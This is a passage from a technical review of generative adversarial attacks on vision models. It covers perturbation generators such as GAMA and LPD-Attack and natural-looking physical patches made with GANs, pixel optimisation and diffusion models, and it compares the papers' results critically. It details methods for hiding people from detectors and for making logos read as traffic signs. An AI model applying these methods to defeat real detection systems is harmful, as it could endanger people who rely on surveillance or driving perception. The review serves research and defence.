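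GAMA's lead over the other generators is less consistent. It was the strongest on every detector with VOC training, but with COCO training, TAP beat it on all four detectors when VGG19 was the surrogate. With COCO training and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the results for GAMA, BIA, TAP and GAP were within two points of each other. GAMA came first in 7 of the 12 surrogate-detector pairings in the supplement.

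DETR and Deformable DETR had the highest clean scores of the four detectors, but under GAMA they scored lower than the other two in every row. EBAD, which attacks a detector's outputs, had much less effect on DETR in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. OSFD, which attacks features as GAMA does, also almost completely disabled DETR. A transformer that turns features into boxes seems to offer little protection once those features are corrupted.

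Combining surrogates didn't help GAMA, although it helped several of the optimisation attacks. Training the generator against all three classifiers at once reduced the average accuracy of VOC classifiers to 43.6%, while training it against VGG19 alone reduced it to 32.7%. Aich and colleagues suggest that the middle-layer features of several surrogates may not add complementary information.

The changes were also fairly easy to weaken. The COCO-trained generator with a DenseNet-169 surrogate reduced the average accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers to 14.2%. Applying a 3×3 median filter to the attacked images raised accuracy to 35.9%, about half the 69.9% the classifiers scored on filtered clean images. A ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images, stayed near 45% under all the attacks, about the same as without an attack. Aich and colleagues ran these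 two tests only on classifiers.

GAMA's case for stealth consists of the pixel limit and some sample images. The paper gives no SSIM, LPIPS or human ratings.

### LPD-Attack: making each place resemble somewhere else

GAMA represents several objects by naming two of them. *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses differences within the picture. Its LPD-Attack compares patches, which here are single cells of a feature map, not visible adversarial patches. In a street scene, one patch may cover a person's head and another a bicycle tyre. The attack tries to make the head stop looking like a head to the classifier and start looking like other parts of the scene.

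For each comparison, LPD-Attack takes a patch q from the altered image's feature map, the patch n from the same place in the clean image, and 128 patches p_r from other places in the clean image. The local loss is

L_local = −log [ e^(q·n/τ) / ( e^(q·n/τ) + Σ e^(q·p_r/τ) ) ],

with τ = 0.07. The fraction is high when q still resembles the original patch more than it resembles the others. Training changes the generator to raise L_local, and so to shrink that fraction. It also raises a global loss, the mean squared difference between clean and altered features. Both losses cover four layers of the surrogate.

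With two comparison patches, q·n/τ might be 3 before the attack and the other two similarities both 1, so the fraction is 20.1/25.5 = 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If the attack lowers q·n/τ to 1 and raises the other two to 2, the fraction falls to 2.7/17.5 = 0.16 and the loss rises to 1.86.

None of this requires labels for the patches or a mask showing where each object begins and ends, because a patch's position is enough to identify its clean counterpart. An object may cover many patches, and a patch may include parts of several objects. Aich and colleagues require only that the comparison patches have different feature values from q, and they say that sampling separate locations easily ensures this. That seems too optimistic for pictures of mostly sky or road, where distant patches can be nearly identical.

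### Local differences and proposal-based attention

The mathematics of the local loss suggests what happens in such areas. The direction in which it pushes q is

(m − n) / τ,

where m is the average of n and all the comparison patches, weighted by how closely each resembles q. In a uniform sky every patch is the same, so m equals n and there is no push at all. Where the scene varies, m and n can differ and the loss can act. LPD-Attack thus has a kind of built-in attention to places that differ from the rest of the picture.

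UEA's attention map depends on objectness, so it gives a car more weight than the road. LPD-Attack doesn't favour objects, so it can attack a patterned wall or a tree as strongly as a person. But it needs no surrogate detector, so it isn't affected by one detector's mistakes about where the objects are. It can also make full use of an object's surroundings, while UEA's weights drop to zero outside the proposals.

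This might help against detectors. OSFD worked better when it suppressed an object's features and also created false signals next to it. LPD-Attack could have a similar effect, because it pulls object patches towards other parts of the scene, including background, and background patches towards other parts that may include objects. But Aich and colleagues did not test LPD-Attack on any detector or compare it with a version that weights patches by objectness.

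The ablation shows that the global and local losses work best together. This fits the formula, because m stays close to n as long as an altered patch strongly resembles its original, so the local loss may need the global loss to start the damage.

### LPD-Attack's results on classifiers

LPD-Attack's advantage appears mainly when both the data and the task change. The table compares it with TAP, its strongest competitor in most tests, and gives the accuracy left after each attack:

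| Target classifier | TAP, trained on VOC | LPD-Attack, trained on VOC | TAP, trained on COCO | LPD-Attack, trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 53.7% | 52.7% | 34.3% | 34.9% |
| Different model, same dataset | 55.3% | 54.4% | 37.1% | 37.0% |
| Trained on the other multi-object dataset | 39.8% | 38.7% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, SVHN | 83.1% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.5% |
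| Bird, car and aircraft types | 88.6% | 73.7% | 74.9% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 45.1% | 42.4% | 27.5% |

TAP and LPD-Attack differ by about a point or less on multi-object classifiers, but LPD-Attack leads by 5 to 25 points on single-label classifiers. Aich and colleagues attribute this lead to comparing local patches, which they say makes the generator less dependent on its training data. The choice of layers may also account for part of the gap, since TAP attacks one hand-picked layer and LPD-Attack uses four.

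The results don't show whether LPD-Attack or GAMA is stronger, even though both papers used the same 10-level limit and shared several authors. With COCO training and a DenseNet-169 surrogate, the baseline attack, GAP, lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers from 73.8% to 73.3% in the LPD-Attack paper and from 73.8% to 38.6% in the GAMA paper. Because the baseline results differ so much, the two papers' margins over GAP can't be compared.

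### Adding a saliency map to GAMA's text guidance

GAMA and LPD-Attack can both spread changes over the whole image. Soor, Pramanick and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Adversarial Approach to Adversarial Attacks Guided by Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Model*, tried to concentrate GAMA's changes in part of the image by combining it with SSAE, an earlier attack based on an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The hybrid keeps GAMA's pull towards the least similar text and uses SSAE's saliency map, scaled from 0 to 1, to control where the changes go.

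Two more loss terms are meant to keep the change subtle. One penalises the overall size of the saliency map, and the other penalises changes in the length of the feature vector. The saliency penalty has a weight of only 0.00001. A map with one value for each of 224×224 pixels has a norm of at most 224, so this penalty can't exceed about 0.002, while the text-guided loss can be hundreds of times larger. Soor and colleagues report no ablation of the saliency map, so its contribution is unknown.

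They measured SSIM on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, two datasets with one main object per image. In these white-box tests the surrogate was also the target:

| Attack | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left on Imagenette | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMA | 48.4–54.5% | 42.1–48.8% | 0.70–0.74 |
| Hybrid | 34.3–40.2% | 35.5–48.3% | 0.91–0.96 |
| SSAE alone | 7.1–8.2% | 11.1–14.8% | 0.95–0.97 |

The ranges cover two classifiers. The hybrid, which adds GAMA's text guidance to SSAE, looks better than GAMA on both attack strength and similarity. But on these datasets, the added guidance made the attack much weaker than SSAE alone, which had an SSIM at least as high.

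On PASCAL VOC, where the targets are multi-label classifiers, the hybrid lowered accuracy by an average of 41.7 percentage points and GAMA lowered it by 42.9. In Soor and colleagues' table, the hybrid beats GAMA in only 6 of 18 pairings of surrogate and target, although they write that it deceives the classifiers better in almost all cases. They also say its VOC images have higher structural similarity than GAMA's, but they don't give scores.

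The comparison may also be unfair because the hybrid may have been allowed larger changes than GAMA. The hybrid can change pixel values by up to 0.2 in either direction, which is 51 levels if the values run from 0 to 1. Of the 18 VOC figures given for GAMA, 17 match those in its original paper, where the limit was 10 levels. The study doesn't show that a saliency map hides a generator's changes from people. It also doesn't show that the hybrid would fool a detector, since Soor and colleagues leave detection to future work.

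### Generators since GAMA

Most later designs address targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the false label. An early approach trained a separate generator for each label. In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Kong and colleagues replaced these with one generator for many labels, which uses CLIP to represent the labels' meaning. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also adds CLIP to a generator attack to improve transfer.

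AIM, from 2025, guides the generator with a second image instead of text. In a targeted attack, this guide image shows the class the attacker wants the target model to report. In an untargeted attack, it comes from some wrong class, which should reduce overfitting to the input image and the surrogate. A small module blends the guide's content into the generator and can be added to existing designs. Dual-Flow, also from 2025, replaces AdvGAN's single pass with a series of steps. It learns a velocity function, which determines how the image changes at each step until it becomes adversarial for the chosen class.

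The AIM and Dual-Flow results are for classifiers. GAMA's detector tests show that success on classifiers can carry over to detectors, but that the ranking of attacks can change with the surrogate and the training images. Gains on ImageNet classifiers are therefore a poor predictor of how much an attack would degrade a detector.

### Shared training data and labels

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, object that many black-box tests let the attacker know too much. In their view, an attacker without access to the target shouldn't know its training data or the number or names of the classes it recognises, and should assume only that the target can recognise what is in the image. They list 18 earlier attacks and find that nearly all used surrogates and targets with overlapping training data and labels.

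The objection matters because models trained on the same data tend to learn similar internal representations, even when their architectures differ. Some of the transfer between them may therefore come from the shared data, in which case a real attacker without that data would do worse.

To remove this advantage, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million images from public websites and trained surrogates on subsets of them. They trained GAP generators against these surrogates and tested the perturbations on ImageNet classifiers. With surrogates that recognised a single class each, accuracy fell on average by 10.7 to 20.5 percentage points, depending on the generator. The smaller of two generator designs did better, possibly because it overfitted less. These figures alone don't isolate the effect of shared data, because a one-class surrogate trained on roughly a thousand images per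 class is also a weaker model to learn from.

GAMA's detector tests provide a more direct comparison, because Aich and colleagues trained the same attacks on both VOC and COCO, the detectors' own training set. When TAP was trained on COCO instead of VOC, the detectors' mAP under attack fell from 32.9% to 11.3% with a VGG19 surrogate and from 34.6% to 13.2% with ResNet-152. GAP and BIA also improved with COCO, but CDA did not. The improvements fit the objection, although COCO is also larger and more varied than VOC, which could help a generator regardless of the target.

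GAMA's own results hardly changed. For VGG19, mAP was 17.0% with VOC and 18.7% with COCO, and for ResNet-152 it was 12.1% and 11.7%. GAMA's success on detectors therefore doesn't seem to depend on access to their training images. The strongest result, 5.6% with DenseNet-169, has no VOC counterpart, so it may still depend on that access.

Knowledge of the labels is harder to rule out. All 20 VOC classes are also COCO classes, so even the VOC-trained GAMA generator learned to disrupt objects the detectors were trained to detect. In Wei and colleagues' still-image tests of UEA, the surrogate and the target shared all 20 VOC classes. The VOC tests of the saliency hybrid also used the same dataset and labels for the surrogate and the targets.

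LPD-Attack's tests on other tasks reduce this overlap the most, but most of them still involve kinds of objects found in the training scenes. VOC includes birds, cars and aeroplanes, the subjects of the three fine-grained datasets. The clearest exception is SVHN, which consists of house-number digits. The VOC-trained generator lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 88.3% on SVHN, compared with 74.3% to 47.5% on CIFAR-100. But accuracy also fell only slightly on STL-10, from 77.6% to 70.5%, even though that dataset contains ordinary animals and vehicles, so the difference in content may not explain the weak result on SVHN.

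How much the objection matters depends on the target. Many public detectors are trained on COCO, so an attacker who assumed this would often be right. But a factory's private detector for faulty welds may be trained on images and labels that have nothing in common with any public dataset. Neither the GAMA nor the LPD-Attack paper tests such a detector.

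## Natural-looking patches from a pretrained GAN

GAMA and LPD-Attack make faint changes, which only help an attacker who can alter the image file. Anyone nearby can see a printed adversarial patch, so it has to look like something ordinary, such as a picture of a dog on a T-shirt.

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) argue in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* that most earlier patches had bright, saturated colours and uncanny patterns that would draw attention to the wearer. So they searched for a patch among the images a pretrained GAN can generate.

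### Searching for a dog picture that hides people

Hu and colleagues mostly used BigGAN, a public image generator trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. It turns a class label and a latent code z of 120 numbers into a small picture. They fixed the label as "dog" and searched only over z.

The search starts from a random code. In each round the generator draws the patch P = G(z), and the program pastes it onto the clothing of every person in a batch of photographs. The detector then processes the photographs, and the gradient of the loss runs back through the detector and the generator to z. The loss is

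L = L_det + 0.1 L_tv.

L_tv adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the patch, which favours smooth images. To compute L_det, the program multiplies each box's objectness score by its probability of being a person, takes the highest product in each photograph and averages these over the batch. If one box in a photograph scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and another scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, only the first contributes to L_det until the attack pushes it below 0.30.

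Unlike UEA's and GAMA's perturbations, the result is a single patch meant to work on any person in any photograph.

### What the limit on the code does

A GAN produces convincing images only from codes like those used in training. Those codes come from a standard normal distribution, so about two thirds of their numbers lie between −1 and 1, and values beyond ±4 are very rare. A search that moves far outside this range may reach codes that produce distorted shapes. Hu and colleagues therefore keep every number in z between −τ and τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. With τ = 1, a step that would take a number from 0.9 to 1.3 leaves it at 1.

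A larger τ lets the search use a wider range of codes but allows stranger pictures. Hu and colleagues made five patches whose codes had different maximum values and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. The less natural patches worked better against YOLOv4-tiny, a small one-stage detector. *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) later tested the same method against YOLOv3-tiny. The mAP under attack was 23.43% with τ = 1 and 13.21% with τ = 100, but the τ = 100 patches looked unrealistic.

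Hu and colleagues call the trade-off inevitable. They argue that detectors learn from huge sets of photographs to ignore natural distortions, so a patch becomes weaker the more it resembles them. If this is right, the trade-off applies to every method of making natural-looking patches, with or without a GAN.

In the main tests, the cap τ was 50, which barely restricts numbers that almost never exceeded 4 in training. The published patches therefore probably look natural more because of the fixed dog label and the ordinary starting code than because of the cap.

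### Results on six detectors

Hu and colleagues made a patch for each of six detectors and tested all of them on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. They used each detector's own boxes on the clean images as the correct answers, so the clean mAP is 100% by definition. The table also includes results for a plain grey square and for an earlier patch by Thys and colleagues that had no restriction on its appearance. The fourth column is an average calculated from the published results.

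| Target model | Grey square | GAN patch made for the target | Average of GAN patches made for the other five | Unrestricted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 12.1% | 39.1% | 2.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 34.9% | 41.1% | 22.5% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5% | 10.0% | 37.8% | 8.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 22.6% | 54.0% | 12.9% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7% | 8.7% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 42.5% | 57.8% | 39.4% |

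The grey square removes between 26% and 38% of the mAP just by covering part of the body, so only the drop beyond that is due to the picture on the patch. The patches transferred well to four of the YOLO detectors, where they left the mAP about 30 points or more lower than the grey square did. They transferred less well to YOLOv4 and hardly at all to Faster R-CNN, where five patches made for YOLO detectors left the mAP on average less than four points lower than the grey square did. The patch made for Faster R-CNN left the five YOLO detectors with an average mAP of 37%, compared with 69% for the grey square.

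Training one patch on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together did not improve transfer. On the three detectors outside that group, the combined patch did worse than the patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny alone. Using several surrogate models did not help GAMA either.

The unrestricted patch beat every GAN patch on every detector. Hu and colleagues list it as a single patch trained on YOLO, yet it was more effective against Faster R-CNN than the GAN patch made for Faster R-CNN. Making a patch look natural therefore seems to weaken the attack on unseen detectors as well as on the surrogate.

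The attack's strength also depended on the patch's subject and size. A bulbul patch reduced its target detector's mAP to 23.4%, a penguin patch to 12.6% and a peacock patch to 25.2%. All three were weaker than the dog patches for the same detectors. Replacing BigGAN with a StyleGAN2 model that generates anime characters left YOLOv4-tiny with an mAP of 34% to 40%. In a test of patch size, mAP was 1.6% with the largest patch and 74.6% with one a third as wide.

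### The printed shirt

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues printed the YOLOv4-tiny patch, 40 cm by 30 cm, on a T-shirt and filmed its wearer next to someone in an ordinary shirt. The two stood about two metres from the camera and moved a step in each direction. YOLOv4-tiny detected the person in the ordinary shirt every time. It detected the patch wearer 23.8% of the time in a laboratory, 24.5% in a living room, 38.5% in a hallway, 43.1% on grass and 44.3% on a balcony.

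These are white-box results, because the search used the same detector. The test also didn't include a shirt with a normal dog photograph, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from having any large picture on the chest.

### How natural people found the patches

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys, each with a separate group of 24 participants. In the first, people saw three GAN patches among 12 patches from two earlier attacks and voted for each one that looked natural. In the second, they saw six GAN patches and six real images. Each image's score is the share of participants who voted for it. Of the examples shown in the paper, three GAN patches scored 62.5%, 66.7% and 75%, two earlier patches scored 8.3% and 50%, and a real photograph of a dog scored 100%.

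The GAN patches clearly look more natural than the patch that scored 8.3%, but at least a quarter of the participants did not find them natural. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches are lower in quality than real images.

The surveys also don't quite measure stealth, because participants judged pictures of patches rather than people wearing them. A slightly deformed dog may go unnoticed on a moving T-shirt, while even a realistic photograph may attract attention if it covers someone's whole chest. A closer test would be to show people a street scene and ask whether anything in it looked odd.

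A natural appearance also seems to help a patch evade software that looks for patches. Wu (2024), in *NAPGuard*, reports that existing methods for detecting patches have low precision on natural-looking ones and generalise poorly to them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark of 11 defences against 13 patch attacks, attributes the difficulty to the distribution of the data rather than to high-frequency detail, which many people had assumed was the cause. If so, defences may improve by training on a wider variety of patches.

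### Logos that detectors mistake for traffic signs

Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) sought the opposite effect a year before Hu and colleagues. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, they searched a pretrained GAN for an object that a detector would mistake for a traffic sign. Their GAN generates logos, which are common on cars, shops and billboards.

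Their loss rewards the detector's confidence in the chosen type of sign and adds a penalty for unusual codes. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the code, the penalty is

ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2.

A code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, like those in the GAN's training, has a penalty of zero. With a standard deviation of 3, the penalty is 2.9. Hu and colleagues' cap limits each number separately, while this penalty depends on the code as a whole and also discourages numbers that bunch too closely around zero. The logos were visibly worse without the penalty.

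The search had 2,000 rounds to find a logo that the detector accepted with high confidence five times in a row. It succeeded in 67% of attempts on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, 76% on one with an Inception v2 backbone and 5% on an SSD with a MobileNet backbone. The successful logos then transferred at these rates:

| Surrogate model | Fooled ResNet-101 version | Fooled Inception v2 version | Fooled SSD |
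|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | – | 64.4% | 16.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | 50.9% | – | 28.1% |
| SSD, MobileNet | 21.4% | 39.3% | – |

The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 101, 57 and 28 logos, so the SSD row in particular is imprecise. Attacks transferred best between the two Faster R-CNNs, which share much of their design. All three detectors had also learned to detect the same three types of sign from the same dataset, the kind of overlap that Jalwana and colleagues criticise.

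Kotuliak and colleagues also printed nine logos and photographed each from six positions. Six of the logos were each made for one of the two Faster R-CNNs, and they fooled the other one with at least 50% confidence in 30 of 36 photographs. No detector reported a sign on either of two ordinary logos.

They conclude from sample images, without a survey, that people can't distinguish the adversarial logos from the GAN's other output. A survey would also need to ask whether the logos resemble traffic signs. A logo GAN can presumably draw red rings and triangles. If a detector mistakes one of those for a sign, the error is more understandable, and other detectors are likely to make it too.

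### BBNP: querying the target

Both of these searches need the detector's gradients. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) presents BBNP, an attack that also searches BigGAN's latent space for a patch that hides people, but uses only the target detector's outputs.

In each round, BBNP adds random noise to the current code to produce 50 to 110 variants. It turns each variant into a patch, submits patched photographs to the target and records the target's confidence that they contain a person. It then moves the code towards the variants that lowered this confidence most. This estimates the gradient using only the target's outputs, and the attack takes up to 110,000 queries. BBNP caps the code at τ = 10 and uses an ordinary image classifier to keep the patch looking like its class.

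BBNP tailors a patch to a detector by querying that detector thousands of times and reading its confidence scores. Lapid and colleagues correctly call this a black-box attack, but their main results don't measure transfer, because each patch was tested on the same detector it was tailored to.

Lapid and colleagues tested transfer separately, by trying the best patch for each detector on the other four. The figures below are average precision for people on INRIA, and the last column is calculated from their results:

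| Target model | Clean | BBNP patch made by querying the target | Average of BBNP patches made on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 23.2% | 41.7% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0% | 16.3% | 50.7% |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0% | 28.6% | 41.1% |
| SSD | 72.4% | 37.2% | 52.2% |
| DETR | 95.4% | 57.3% | 77.9% |

Patches made without querying the target detector left 12 to 34 points more of its average precision intact than patches made with queries. DETR, the transformer detector, was the most resistant in both columns. The results with queries are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of eight settings. On DETR, the eight settings left 57.3% to 77.7% of average precision intact, so the worst did no better than transferring patches without queries.

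BBNP clearly beat the other query-based attacks in the comparison. The evidence that it beats white-box attacks is weaker. Lapid and colleagues write that BBNP did better than both white-box methods on YOLOv5s and SSD, but their table shows it beating only one on each detector. On DETR, Hu and colleagues' method left 86.6%, even though it had access to the gradients that BBNP had to estimate. Lapid and colleagues ran the white-box methods with default settings, which may not suit a transformer like DETR.

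They also asked 40 people to rate the naturalness of nine patches from 1 to 7, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100. The three BBNP patches averaged 72.3, the three made with Hu and colleagues' method averaged 59.6, and the three unrestricted patches averaged 14.6. But the scores for Hu and colleagues' patches were 25, 54 and 100, while BBNP's ranged from 58 to 85. Three patches per method are too few, given this much variation, to establish that BBNP's patches are generally more natural. The score of 100 probably means only that the patch had the highest average rating, since 40 people are unlikely to have all given it a 7.

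### Training a GAN to attack, or searching a finished one

All the searches described so far leave the generator unchanged. The alternative, closer to AdvGAN, is to train the GAN and the attack together. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022) compares the two approaches on YOLOv3. The task is also harder than hiding the person behind the patch, because the patch stays at one position in the image and has to suppress the objects around it.

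Realism and attack strength were hard to balance in combined training. The GAN has to learn what flowers look like from photographs, while the detector's loss pushes the patch towards whatever disrupts detection. One training schedule produced badly distorted patches that had no effect on nearby objects. Another suppressed more objects, but its patches no longer looked like flowers. The best schedule updated the generator twice per round, once for realism and once for the attack. It produced recognisable flowers, though the patch changed from a dandelion to a daisy during training and was less effective than a conventional patch.

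Searching a pretrained GAN for patches gave more realistic images, especially with BigGAN, but the patches tended to turn black. Varying the patch's brightness and contrast during the search prevented this.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues then trained one patch of each kind for general use and tested it on 45 COCO images:

| Patch | mAP | Average precision for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 80.3% |
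| Plain black square | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Conventional patch, no limit on appearance | 3.4% | 28.4% |
| Hu and colleagues' method, daisy | 3.8% | 40.4% |
| Pretrained BigGAN, three versions | 3.8–4.4% | 32.0–41.8% |
| Pretrained DCGAN (a smaller GAN) | 3.8% | 41.2% |
| DCGAN trained together with the attack | 3.9% | 46.0% |

A plain black square already lowers mAP from 43.8% to 4.2%, so the mAP column is almost useless for judging the attacks. The black square's effect may also help explain why the searches drifted towards black. The results for people are more informative, because every adversarial patch did better there than the black square, and the best BigGAN patch came close to the conventional one.

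Combined training was the weakest of the attacks on people. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried it only with DCGAN, because training BigGAN takes far more computing power, so the fair comparison is with the pretrained DCGAN. The pretrained DCGAN did slightly better, at 41.2% compared with 46.0%, but its patch was no longer recognisable as a flower. The results therefore support searching a good pretrained model, but they don't rule out combined training with a stronger GAN.

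### Is the latent space too small?

*AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) argues that a GAN's extremely limited latent space forces a trade-off between naturalness and attack strength. Its first abstract (2023) instead criticized GAN methods for needing a lot of computation and not always producing natural-looking patterns. Hu and colleagues had themselves suggested that the latent space might be too limited. When they trained a patch to withstand rotation, blur, creases and other distortions together, it left YOLOv4-tiny at 60.4% under those distortions, barely better than the 63.4% for a patch trained without them.

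AdvART and DAP, two attacks with the same first author, drop the GAN and change the pixels of the patch directly. The attacker chooses an ordinary picture N, and the loss rewards a patch P for resembling it:

L = L_det − β cos²(P, N) + 0.5 L_tv,

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two lists of pixel values and β sets the weight of the resemblance. This is the form given for DAP. The formula printed for AdvART squares a negative number and would reward patches for being unlike N, presumably by mistake. *MVPatch* (2023) also uses visual similarity instead of a generative model.

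Cosine similarity is a weak test of resemblance. A plain grey square has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to any picture whose pixel values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The finished AdvART patch's SSIM of 0.95 with its target picture is better evidence that the two looked alike.

If the latent space were the main obstacle, pixel methods should be consistently stronger. The published mAP scores, without added distortions at test time, don't show that:

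| Target model | GAN patch | AdvART | DAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.1% | 20.8% | 19.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.9% | 15.8% | 32.6% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.0% | 34.9% | 6.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 22.6% | 17.7% | 24.7% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv7 | 60.8% | – | 17.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.5% | – | 19.2% |

Each pixel method beats the GAN patch on only two of the first five detectors. DAP has a large lead on the last two detectors. AdvART was at a disadvantage because its patch, unlike the GAN patch, was trained to withstand distortions.

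Two of the figures need caution. AdvART's 34.9% on YOLOv3-tiny is probably a copying error, because the paper's four results for its YOLOv3-tiny patch are identical to those Hu and colleagues published for their YOLOv3 patch. DAP's 6.5% on the same detector is also the result for the largest patch in its test of patch sizes. At the size the DAP paper equates with one of Hu and colleagues' settings, DAP's result was 15.4%, worse than the GAN patch's 10.0%.

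DAP held up better than the GAN patch on creased clothing, but DAP had trained on creases and the GAN patch had not. With simulated creases and other distortions, YOLOv3-tiny's mAP rose from 10.0% to 69.2% against the GAN patch and from 6.5% to 15.4% against DAP. (That 15.4% is again identical to a figure in the patch-size test.) When Guesmi and colleagues trained GAN patches with noise, rotation and creases, the mAP was 29.8% with τ = 1 and 21.5% with τ = 100. If they measured these scores under similar distortions, most of the gap between the GAN patch and DAP comes from the training and a smaller part from the GAN.

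The same experiment directly tests the objection. If transformations weaken the patches because the latent space is too small, they should do less harm when τ is larger. Adding them raised the mAP by 6.4 points with τ = 1 and by 8.3 points with τ = 100. The larger τ made the patches stronger overall but no better at withstanding transformations. A longer latent code does not seem to be enough either, since StyleGAN2 produced weaker patches than BigGAN even though its code has 512 numbers and BigGAN's has 120. The range of images that the GAN can generate may matter more.

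Pixel methods also lose attack strength when the patch has to look natural. Without the similarity term, DAP's patch turned into conspicuous noise and cut YOLOv3-tiny's score to 2.5%, compared with 6.5% with the term. The choice of picture also made a large difference: the score was 18.4% with a bicycle and 42.7% with a cat. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument that any natural-looking patch gives up some strength.

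AdvART appears to produce more natural-looking patches than the GAN. Twenty people rated one of its patches 94.5% on average for naturalness and the absence of conspicuous patterns, and rated a GAN patch 47.8%. However, the survey used only one patch from each method, and Lapid and colleagues' ratings show how much GAN patches vary. In a test with printed T-shirts, AdvART hid the wearer from YOLOv4-tiny 72% of the time and the GAN patch 55%. Hu and colleagues' own shirt had hidden its wearer 56% to 76% of the time, depending on the location.

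A GAN limits the attacker to images it can generate, while a pixel method allows any image. Hu and colleagues expected better generative models to close the remaining gap with real images, and *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) pursued that idea by replacing the GAN with a diffusion model.

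## Diffusion-model patches and transfer between detector families

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures, and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise over, say, 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, a public model, does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent code, which has an eighth of the image's width and height. A text description guides every step, and a decoder turns the finished code into pixels.

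*DiffPatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses Stable Diffusion to make patches that hide people. This team is different from the one that limited a generator's changes to key regions. The results here come from the paper's April 2025 revision.

### Starting from a chosen picture

Unlike the GAN searches, DiffPatch starts from a picture the attacker chooses, such as a colourful cat, and is designed to keep it recognisable. A mask separates the cat from its background, so the patch doesn't have to be square.

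DiffPatch first finds a latent code that reproduces the picture. It encodes the picture and runs the denoising formula backwards, which adds noise in a repeatable way. It stops after 25 of 50 steps, when the code is part picture and part noise.

Denoising this code doesn't automatically bring the picture back. Stable Diffusion exaggerates the influence of the text by combining two noise predictions, one made with the description and one with an empty description:

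e = 7.5 e_text − 6.5 e_empty.

An error of 0.01 in e_text becomes an error of 0.075 in e, and such errors build up from step to step. DiffPatch corrects them with null-text inversion, an existing image-editing method. At each step, it adjusts the numbers that represent the empty description until the denoised code returns to the recorded path. The model can then rebuild the picture almost exactly.

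The attack adds a change δ to the halfway code. In each round, the model denoises the altered code into a patch, and the program pastes it onto the people in a batch of photographs. The program then uses the detector's loss to update δ. Each number in δ must stay between -0.5 and 0.5, which limits how far the patch can drift from the original picture.

Computing an exact gradient would mean passing it through 25 runs of a large network, which takes too much memory. Wang and colleagues leave the network out of this calculation, so each step only multiplies the gradient by a constant. In effect, the search computes how the finished code should change and applies a rescaled version of that change to the halfway code.

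Wang and colleagues also replaced Hu and colleagues' loss, which counted only the most confident box in each photograph. DiffPatch averages the scores of all boxes that sufficiently overlap a real person. If the boxes on three people score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the older loss is 0.8, and hiding the second person doesn't lower it. The DiffPatch loss is 0.5, and lowering any of the scores reduces it. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, training was steadier with the new loss and reached high success rates sooner.

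### A near tie with the GAN patch

Wang and colleagues report that DiffPatch beat an unrestricted patch by 10.1 percentage points on YOLOv4-tiny, but they trained the DiffPatch patch on YOLOv4-tiny itself and the other patch on YOLOv2. The table below gives attack success rates on INRIA only for patches trained on YOLOv4-tiny and two controls. The third column is an average calculated from the published results.

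| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny (surrogate) | Seven other YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | DETR | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPatch | 79.1% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 46.5% |
| GAN patch (Hu and colleagues' method) | 78.9% | 35.5% | 25.1% | 41.5% | 48.3% |
| Earlier diffusion patch (*Diffusion to Confusion*) | 75.0% | 34.6% | 25.0% | 34.2% | 39.7% |
| T-SEA (no limit on appearance) | 56.8% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 36.3% | 32.1% |
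| Ordinary picture, no attack | 36.9% | 24.7% | 23.3% | 33.6% | 27.3% |
| Plain grey | 30.0% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 34.4% | 16.5% |

DiffPatch and the GAN patch are almost equally strong. The GAN patch did better on six of the ten detectors that neither patch was trained on, although DiffPatch had a slightly higher average. DiffPatch's irregular outline put it at a disadvantage. When Wang and colleagues tested random-noise patches of equal area, the square one hid more people than the irregular one on ten of the eleven detectors.

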